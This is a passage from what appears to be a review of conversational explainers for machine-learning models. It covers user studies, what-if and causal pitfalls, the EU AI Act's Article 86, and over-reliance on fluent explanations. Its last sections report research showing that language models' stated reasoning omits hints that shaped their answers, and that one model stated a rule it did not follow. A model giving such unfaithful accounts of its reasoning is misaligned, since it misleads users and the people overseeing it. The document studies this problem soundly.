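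Two of the paper's totals for attributions, 49.3% and 76.0%, do not quite match its scores for the two types of question, which imply about 44.3% and 71.6%. The improvement is about 27 percentage points either way.

Without help, people were bad at recognising what they could not know. On out-of-scope attribution questions, people who had only the chart did almost the same as random guessing, which would have got about 28% right. People with ICE curves did even worse, presumably because the curves seemed to contain the answers.

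Someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60% on the whole quiz, higher than three of the six groups did. But accuracy on the four questions that the attribution chart could answer rose from 67.6% with the chart alone to 80.4% with the full system, so the system did not simply teach people to answer "cannot tell". For ICE curves, the rise was 13.4 points.

The most reliable comparison is between the two kinds of chat, because their users had the same instructions and spent about the same time on the study. The full system did significantly better on out-of-scope questions, by 16 points for attribution charts and 26 for ICE curves. Explaining a chart's limits was useful, but people learned more when they also saw an analysis that could answer their question.

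Comparisons with the chart-only groups are less fair. The researchers told chat users to find out what the chart could and could not show, and gave them sample questions that resembled the quiz. Chat users spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who had only the chart. The researchers had also written the common mistakes from the interviews into the system's descriptions, and the quiz tested for the same kinds.

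No group in the online study used an ordinary conversational explainer, which runs a suitable analysis but doesn't mention the limits of the first chart. The researchers left it out because it had not reliably helped in the interviews. The study therefore cannot show how much of the full system's advantage came from explaining the limits and how much from seeing a second kind of chart. Conversational explainers like TalkToModel already provide the second chart, so a developer deciding whether to add warnings about scope would need to know how much the warnings themselves help.

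Even users of the full system got more than a third of the out-of-scope questions wrong. They took the quiz soon after the chat, and might have done worse a month later. The system also made mistakes, choosing a suitable analysis for only 83 of the 100 user questions that the researchers checked.

Asking people whether they understood would not have revealed the problem. The groups rated the explanations about equally easy to understand, although their quiz scores were very different.

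The quiz may be too strict in marking a reasonable guess wrong because it comes from common sense instead of the chart. For example, if late payments lowered someone's score, paying on time would probably raise it. But common sense is less helpful with something like the number of credit lines, and a person who thinks the chart supports their guess has no reason to check it.

### What a what-if question changes

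An explanation that answers a question about the model may not answer the corresponding question about the world. In the sample conversation that Slack and colleagues published, adding 10 to the patients' body mass index raised the share predicted to have diabetes to 69.9%. TalkToModel changed only that number in each patient's record and ran the model again, so the result doesn't show how many patients would have diabetes if they actually gained weight.

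If the patients really gained that much weight, their glucose levels would probably change too, so the model would receive different inputs. The 69.9% is a share of the model's predictions, not a measure of how many people have the disease. The model has learned only that weight and diabetes are associated in its data, which does not show how much of the diabetes the weight caused.

A simple example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose savings have no effect on whether people repay their loans. People with a stable income repay 90% of the time and everyone else 40% of the time, whether or not they have savings. But 90% of savers have a stable income, compared with 50% of non-savers. The repayment rates are then

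savers: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%

non-savers: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

A model whose only input is whether someone has savings would correctly predict that savers repay 85% of the time and non-savers 65%. If a user asks what would happen if a non-saver had savings, the faithful answer is that the predicted chance of repayment would rise by 20 percentage points. But if a charity gave savings to every non-saver, the recipients would still repay 65% of the time.

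Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to know. The applicant wants to know how the lender's model will respond, and acquiring savings would raise the score. The lender might want to know whether encouraging customers to save would reduce defaults, but the model can't be used to determine that. The pneumonia model is a more dangerous case, because a doctor who is correctly told that asthma lowers the model's predicted risk might conclude that asthma protects patients.

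Applicants need to be careful with what-if answers, because real changes rarely come one at a time. Someone who starts a new job has spent no time in it. If a model uses both employment status and years in the current job, a what-if that changes only employment status could give a higher score than the applicant would really get. A conversational explainer could change both features together, but someone has to know that they are connected. To predict what will happen to people, we need evidence from outside the model, such as a trial or a well-supported account of what causes what.

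### A true reason can be a bad reason

The explanation "The main reason was your lack of a steady job" can mean that this feature lowered the applicant's score most, or that it was a good reason to refuse the loan. If the explanation is faithful, the reader may infer only the first.

A SHAP explanation does not show that the prediction was accurate. The neural network that scored Alex was wrong about 27% of the time, and SHAP can explain the wrong predictions as well as the right ones, because its values add up to the score minus the average in both cases. To find out whether low-scoring applicants fail to repay, the lender has to look at what happened to earlier borrowers, but those records don't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

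A true explanation does not show whether a model's decisions are fair. Suppose many of the applicants without steady jobs are caring for relatives. The explanation would be true for each of them, but it would not show whether the lender refuses carers more often than other people who are just as likely to repay. Finding that out requires data on many applicants, and whether any difference is acceptable is a legal or moral judgment.

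An accurate and fair score would still not fully justify the refusal. In the loan example, the lender decided to reject everyone who scored below 0.5. It could have chosen a lower threshold or offered a smaller loan. Its reasons for not doing so may be good, but they are not in the trained model, so analysing the model will not reveal them.

Faithful explanations are valuable partly because they can expose bad reasons for a decision. If the lender's records wrongly show that the applicant has no job, the explanation points to the error. If the model penalised the applicant for their postcode, the explanation gives them grounds to complain.

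### What Article 86 requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system to make the decision, such as a lender, must provide the explanation, even if another company built the system.

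The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Loan refusals can qualify because, as the trade association Leaseurope notes, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

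The article does not specify a method. A SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough, because it leaves out the system's role in the procedure. The refused applicant would also need to know, for instance, that the lender automatically rejects scores below 0.5, or that an employee can overrule the model. A conversational explainer with access only to the trained model cannot supply this information.

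Article 86 does not require the lender to prove that its decision was correct or fair. But according to the Act's preamble (in Springlex's unofficial copy), the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that it must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that most applicants misread would not do this well, even if all its numbers were correct.

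It is less clear when people can start to use this right. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in July, amends the AI Act. It keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application but postpones the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* does not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on a literal reading Article 86 already applies.

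But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III rules and does not mention Article 86 separately. Until then, a lender could argue that its model is not yet a high-risk system under the Act and that Article 86 therefore does not cover it.

The amended Article 111 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts from the Act high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps its current model unchanged might therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86.

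Applicants may still have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that this may limit its practical effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union already requires an explanation that enables people to understand and challenge automated credit assessments like the one in the Austrian phone case. Article 86 may matter more when an employee makes the final decision using a model's score, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

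## What dialogue does for users, compared with dashboards

A conversational explainer can help users in some ways and not others. Suppose a loan officer uses one to review the refused applicant, who has savings but no steady job. The officer may quickly find an answer, such as that a job would have raised the score to 0.9. The officer may also learn enough about the model to guess its score for the next applicant, or may simply trust the model more. The most valuable result would be a better decision, which sometimes means overruling the model.

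An officer can achieve one of these outcomes without the others, for example by copying 0.9 from the screen without learning anything about the model, or by trusting a score that is wrong. Researchers have compared conversation with dashboards on all four outcomes, and conversation has the clearest advantage in helping users find answers.

### Finding an answer

Slack and colleagues tested how well people find answers with TalkToModel and with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, such as doctors, pharmacists and medical scribes, nearly all of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Another 13 participants were machine-learning professionals with graduate-level training or more. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with each tool. The two sets of questions covered similar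 topics but used different patients and numbers, and the order of the tools varied at random.

Participants could choose "Could not determine", and the published accuracy figures exclude the questions where they did. The last column is accuracy multiplied by the share of questions answered.

| Group | Tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
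| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine-learning professionals | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine-learning professionals | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

People were also about twice as fast with TalkToModel. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds, compared with 158.8 seconds for the dashboard.

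Nearly half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for an individual prediction. To answer either, users had to open the feature importance tab, switch to explanations of single cases, select the right patient, and rank the features. The dashboard opens on the importance figures for the whole dataset, so some users probably read the answer from the wrong chart. A better layout might have prevented some of these mistakes, but users of any dashboard have to know where to look.

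Most of the healthcare workers found TalkToModel easier (82%) and would rather use it in future (73%). Only seven of the 13 professionals would rather use it, although the 13 got every question they answered with it right. One professional wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

### What the questions tested

Slack and colleagues gave participants ready-worded questions, such as where age ranked in importance for patient 188. Participants could type such a question into TalkToModel almost unchanged and pick the matching option. With the dashboard, they had to translate it into a series of clicks. The study therefore shows that conversation helps people who already have a precise question, but it provides little evidence about people who don't know what to ask.

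Slack and colleagues do not explain how they decided which answers were correct. Two of the five questions in each set ask for a predicted probability or a count of errors, so there is little doubt about the right answer. The other three are about feature importance, where the answer depends on the method. TalkToModel may use LIME for a given patient, while explainerdashboard uses SHAP. If the two tools ranked a patient's features differently and the answer key followed TalkToModel, someone who read the dashboard correctly would be marked wrong. Slack and colleagues describe all the questions as straightforward to answer with either tool, which suggests that the tools agreed, but they do not report checking this.

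Even with a flawless answer key, this would test whether participants could retrieve an explanation, not whether the explanation was faithful to the model. If an attribution misdescribed the model and the key contained the same attribution, participants who copied it would be marked correct. The test also did not measure understanding, because participants had the tool throughout and never had to predict the model's behaviour without it.

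### Deciding whether to follow the model

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven features such as income and credit history. Participants first decided alone, then saw a trained model's advice and could change their minds. The model was right about seven of the ten applicants.

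The researchers divided the participants into five groups. One saw only the advice. Another could also use a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a what-if tool. A third got the same explanations by choosing questions from menus in a chat. A fourth used a version of that chat that steered users towards the features they had named as reasons for their first decision. The last group could type questions to a GPT-4 agent, which ran the same explanation methods and described the results in its own words.

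| Group | Agreed with the model | Final accuracy | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Menu chat | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Steered menu chat | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Language-model agent | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

All four groups with explanations agreed with the model significantly more than the group with advice only, but there was no significant difference in accuracy. The averages show why. There are only two possible decisions, so a person who rejects good advice is wrong and a person who rejects bad advice is right. Out of ten applicants,

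correct decisions = 7 − good advice rejected + bad advice rejected

This is roughly 6.2 = 7 − 1.7 + 0.9 for the advice-only group and 6.3 = 7 − 0.9 + 0.2 for the group with the language-model agent. On average, people who had the agent's explanations rejected about 0.8 fewer pieces of good advice and about 0.7 fewer pieces of bad advice than people who had advice alone. They were more willing to follow the model but no better at telling when it was wrong.

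Following the model more often was reasonable in itself, since someone who always agreed with it would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. But a lender that asks an employee to review a model's decisions presumably wants the employee to catch some of the mistakes. With the agent, people who had started with the right answer gave it up in about nine out of ten cases when the model was wrong. A more accurate model would make this over-reliance rarer without making the reviewer any more useful.

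The dashboard also led to over-reliance. The share of people who kept a correct answer fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard, and then to 0.11 with the agent. Both drops are statistically significant, but the menu chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard. The extra harm therefore seems to come from the language-model agent rather than the chat format. The cause could be the agent's fluent prose, the freedom to type any question, or mistakes in the agent's descriptions, but the study cannot separate these.

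There are two other reasons for caution. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, so their scores for keeping a correct answer rest on very few decisions. He et al. also added the agent group after registering their hypotheses, so the comparison with that group was exploratory.

Chat was slower in this study. The average session lasted 34 minutes with the dashboard, 52 with the menu chat and 62 with the agent, but the chat users had to see at least two different explanations for each applicant. Slack and colleagues had used a fairer test of speed, measuring how long it took to answer one set question rather than complete a whole session.

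### Whether people understood the model better

He and colleagues tested whether conversation gives users a better understanding of the AI system than a dashboard does, and found no support for it. People who used the menu chats rated their own understanding slightly higher on several questions, but none of the differences was significant. In their abstract, He and colleagues still write that conversation can have this benefit.

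The study also measured "objective feature understanding" by asking participants to name the three features that had most influenced their decision and comparing these with the model's SHAP ranking for the same applicant. The group with the language-model agent matched the ranking significantly less well than the other groups with explanations did.

This measure is imperfect because it compares the participant's reasons with the model's. A loan officer might know that the model relied on credit history and still base the decision on income. But the result is worrying alongside the agreement scores, because people who used the agent followed the model as often as any other group, yet gave reasons that least resembled the model's.

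Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested understanding more directly. Their 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data. It had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. Both groups could see the same charts of each feature's effect on the prediction. One group could also ask a language model about the charts, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers.

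Participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each one. The researchers then took away the chat and the written guidance. Participants made new predictions and answered questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong.

| Measure | Chat | Written guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | Model alone: 120.6 |
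| Correct answers about how the model behaves | 50% | 47% | Guessing: 20% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% | Guessing: 17% |

The groups did not differ significantly. Neither group used the available help much, so the chat had little opportunity to improve anyone's understanding. With about 21 people per group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a larger sample to change the result much, because the differences were so small, but that is too confident for a study of this size.

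Both groups did beat the model, which people in the loan study failed to do, but they had advantages the loan reviewers lacked. The researchers had told them that the model was flawed, they had seen its mistakes, and most people can guess that strong winds don't encourage cycling. The study had no group without explanations, so these advantages may account for the whole improvement.

### Why the results seem to conflict

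Slack and colleagues found a large benefit from conversation, He and colleagues found that it increased over-reliance, and Kruschel and colleagues found no difference. These results are compatible because the participants did different tasks.

| Task | Where the correct answer came from | Role of the chat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer set questions about a diabetes model | An analysis that the tool could run | Replaced a dashboard | Faster and more accurate answers |
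| Decide whether loan applicants are creditworthy | The dataset's record for each applicant | Replaced a dashboard | No gain in accuracy; more over-reliance with the agent |
| Predict bike rentals | The actual number of rentals | Added to a dashboard | No detectable difference from written guidance |

In the diabetes study, the tool could calculate the answer, so the best strategy was to ask it and copy the reply. The same strategy led to over-reliance in the loan study, because the explanations showed how the model had arrived at its advice but not whether the applicant would repay.

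The bike study compared two kinds of help for people who already had the charts. TalkToModel helped mainly by sparing people a search through the dashboard, and a chat placed beside a dashboard cannot do that if users have already found the relevant chart. The chat's content also matters. In the *Explanation Navigator* study, for example, quiz scores improved when the chat explained what a chart could not show.

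### Feeling that one understands

He and colleagues suggest that their participants over-relied on the model because of the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe that we understand how something works better than we do. Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Similarly, a user who has read several clear explanations of a model may feel that they understand it, and may follow its advice for that reason.

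The study did not measure this illusion, which would have required comparing how well people thought they understood the model with how well they could predict its behaviour. People who rated their understanding and trust higher did tend to over-rely more. But people generally inclined to trust automated systems also gave higher ratings for understanding, and they might follow advice even without the illusion. Fatigue is another possible cause of the over-reliance, since the group that over-relied most had the longest sessions.

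Adding text to a chart can make people feel that they understand a model better. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

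Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the charts better or made better decisions. They acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand, or may have created an illusion of understanding by making the model seem more credible. Trust rose mainly in people whose sense of understanding had risen, which is consistent with both explanations.

The researchers had told the language model to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so its explanation of a heatmap for finding faulty circuit boards ended by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That improvement is a good reason to trust the tool, but it doesn't explain the chart. Some of the increase in trust may have come from such additions.

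Lukassen and colleagues, using language models as readers, tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any text at all. They found that placebo text, which gave no real explanation, accounted for the increase in confidence. In another experiment, also with language models as readers, narratives seemed to make it harder to spot unreliable predictions about unusual cases. These results are only a hint about how people would respond.

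Conversation often makes people more confident, but not always. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants often preferred a chatbot for its usefulness and efficiency but leaned towards the dashboard as the one they could use with confidence. They worried that the chatbot was opaque and might give inconsistent answers. By contrast, 78% of the healthcare workers who used TalkToModel felt more confident in their answers with it than with the dashboard. Slack and colleagues nevertheless warn that their system could give people with little technical expertise "a false sense of trust".

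How much people say they trust a system also doesn't reliably predict how much they rely on it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the system. To test whether a chat causes over-reliance, a developer has to include some wrong predictions and see whether users follow them.

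### Explanations that persuade

Other experiments have examined how people respond when a language model gives reasons for an answer. These reasons are arguments that the answer is correct and need not describe how any model produced it. The experiments are still relevant to conversational explainers because they test whether fluent reasons help people recognise mistakes.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question. Half of its answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

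| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

The wrong answers were popular because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time.

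A conversational explainer depends on users asking follow-up questions, but a satisfying first reply may leave them not wanting to ask any. When Theta's answer was wrong, an explanation cut the share of people who wanted to ask more from about two-thirds to just over a quarter (last column).

Explanations helped when they contained visible contradictions: people relied less on wrong answers with such explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation. One explanation stated that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. A loan applicant would be less likely to notice a comparable mistake, such as a reply that reverses the sign of a SHAP value, unless the reply also showed the value and explained its sign.

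### Arguments for and against

If one-sided reasons persuade people of wrong answers, a system could also give them reasons to doubt. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow a physics or mathematics argument but usually could not solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from a language model were correct, and half of the answers were wrong.

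Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Three others also saw either an argument for it, arguments on both sides, or the reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote before answering. The last group saw a summary of the trace.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments that were right | Rated the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
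| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

The one-sided argument got the highest rating for helping people understand how the AI had reached its answer. But a different language model had been given the answer and wrote the argument afterwards to justify it, so the rating measures how plausible the argument was. People who saw the argument also accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

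People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. People were just as accurate overall with the reasoning trace, and the summary of the trace also led them to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The difference between 54.2% and 46.9%, about seven judgments in a hundred, could easily be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are promising, particularly where accepting a wrong answer is the more serious mistake, but they need a larger test.

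The steered chat in the loan study grew out of a similar idea, that a system should offer evidence for and against a person's decision. It compared the features participants relied on with those that influenced the model, but brought no significant improvement over the ordinary menu chat. One possible reason is that knowing how the two sets of features differ does not show whether the person or the model is right.

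An ordinary attribution has the same limitation, even when it includes features that count for and against the applicant. The refused applicant's savings count in favour and the missing job counts against, but both values describe how the model arrived at 0.3. An argument against the refusal would need evidence that 0.3 is the wrong score. For example, the model might often have underestimated people with savings and no job, or the lender's record of the applicant's employment might be out of date. A conversational explainer could run TalkToModel's search for error-prone groups whenever it explains a prediction, even if the user doesn't ask.

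## When a language model explains its own answers

A lender could ask a language model to decide on a loan instead of using the loan formula. The lender would describe the applicant in a prompt, get the answer "refuse", and then ask why. The model might reply, "The applicant has savings but no steady job, so repayment is uncertain." This reply is a self-explanation, so the lender has no SHAP table or recomputed score to compare it with.

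### Reasons that come after the answer

A language model computes each token from all the text so far. When the lender asks why it made a decision, the model generates its answer the same way, from text that includes the decision. This process doesn't guarantee that the explanation matches what influenced the decision. The explanation could still be accurate, since the same network produced both, but the model could also give a sensible reason for a decision that had a different cause.

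A reasoning trace written before the answer, also called a chain of thought, can influence that answer because the model uses the trace to generate it. The trace can also leave out other influences on the answer.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman showed in 2023 that a language model's explanation can omit a cause of its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer always came first. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option that this pattern favoured, but their explanations never mentioned the order of the options. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed arguments for it. The researchers could tell that the order was a cause without looking inside the models, because changing the order changed the answers.

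Those two models are long out of date, but researchers have repeated the test on newer ones by planting hints, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 more recent reasoning models had followed a misleading hint. The model left the hint entirely unmentioned in only 11.8% of these cases. In more than half, however, it left the hint out of the answer shown to the user, usually after mentioning it in its reasoning. Step-3.5-Flash omitted the hint from its answer in this way 94.7% of the time, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

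These rates are approximate, because someone has to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6%.

Hint tests also cover only one influence, which the researchers chose. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that the newest models increasingly ignore hints, and a hint that doesn't affect the answer can't show whether the model would have admitted to using it. The paper therefore tests something more general.

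### Predicting the model from its explanation

Suppose the language model refuses the applicant with savings and no job, and an observer has to guess what it would decide about someone with a job and no savings. The refusal alone gives little help, since either feature might matter more. If the model explains that it refused because the applicant had no job, the observer will guess that it would approve the second applicant. We can check this guess by giving the model the second applicant's case.

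Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers. On this view, an explanation is informative if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the normalized gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, meaning the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. A rise from 50% to 55% gives a gain of only 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. A negative gain means observers did better without the explanations.

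The researchers tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of related cases. Six of the seven datasets were tables on topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. The seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the tables, both cases in a pair came from the dataset and differed in at most two features. Each model answered the first case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

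| Language model | Predictions correct without explanation | Predictions correct with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

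All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest. Gains rose with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models, and more reasoning before the answer made little difference. The models all date from 2025, and these results give no strong reason to assume that their larger successors explain themselves better.

Even with the explanations, the predictors were wrong about nearly one case in five. Some errors are unavoidable because a language model can give different answers to the same question. But a predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have had a normalized gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using that model's explanations, so most of the shortfall from 100% is not due to randomness.

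The last column of the table counts explanations the paper calls "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing them. The name may be slightly too strong, since the count includes any cases that all five would also have got wrong without the explanation.

### A rule that the model did not follow

GPT-5.2 gave one of these misleading explanations in a dilemma about a self-driving car that has lost its brakes. The car can continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures".

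The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. The stated rule still required the car to continue, so anyone who relied on the explanation would have predicted that, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both of its choices killed the men, which would fit a preference for saving women, but the rule fits only the first choice. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Each choice was a single output, so chance may have played a part.

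Explanations were generally least useful for these dilemmas, with an average normalized gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%. Two models tested on questions about social stereotypes also had low gains, of 2.9% and 9.4%. Explanations can therefore be good on average but poor on sensitive subjects, where people may particularly want to know the model's reasons.

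When predicting incomes, the models gave misleading explanations more often if the second person had a different education or occupation, but not if the person differed in race, sex or age. The misleading explanations therefore do not show that the models were hiding prejudice. The paper suggests that models may simply be poor at describing how they use the most relevant features. There were exceptions, such as an income case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned neither race nor marital status but changed its prediction when both were different.

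### Explanations written by other models

Almost any sensible explanation, even one unrelated to the model's decision, might help a predictor. Without explanations, for example, the predictors too often expected the answer to change between the two cases. Any text that made the first answer seem well supported might have corrected this.

To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family.

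| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations were more useful than those written by other models, even when the other model was stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a second employee, who was better educated and had been there longer. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other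 model's.

The differences are small, though. Explanations from other models, which were given only the model's answer, produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the gain could therefore come from a good guess about how any language model would approach the case. What the explanations have in common may still be true, because language models learn from similar text and may well use similar criteria.

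Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found something similar with questions about short passages of text. They also compared self-explanations with explanations produced by altering the passage to find the sentence that most influenced the model's answer. Using each explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

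| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, reported in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own reasons, given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Reasons the model gave after answering improved predictions far less than the template did. Rewriting the analysis as fluent prose removed most of its benefit, perhaps because the rewriter had to fit it into one concise sentence. Reasoning written before the answer helped most, but much of that benefit came from information about the passage rather than the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and still added an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted the other models' answers.

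A model's reasoning is not always more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards. In an earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), the two were about equally useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen 3 models' short explanations were more useful than their reasoning, which was about five times as long. Hong and Roth's experiment also included people, who predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately when they had its explanations.

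### Whether a model knows itself better than an observer does

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* attributes the small advantage of self-explanations to privileged access, meaning information about a model available to the model but not to an outside observer. But the advantage might have a simpler cause. The outside observers who wrote the other explanations had seen only one of the model's answers, and might have written equally useful explanations after seeing thousands.

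Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether privileged access helps a model predict its own behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict itself and, separately, the other model, from the same evidence. If privileged access had helped, each model would have predicted itself better than the other model could, but the other model did just as well.

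Other experiments suggest that models do have privileged access to their own behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), training changed a model's behaviour while the explanations in its training data stayed the same. The model's own explanations matched its new behaviour more closely than the explanations in the training data did. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

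Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, then tested whether the explanations helped other models predict that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Tests with weak predictors may therefore make self-explanations look better than they are.

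### Prediction without the real reason

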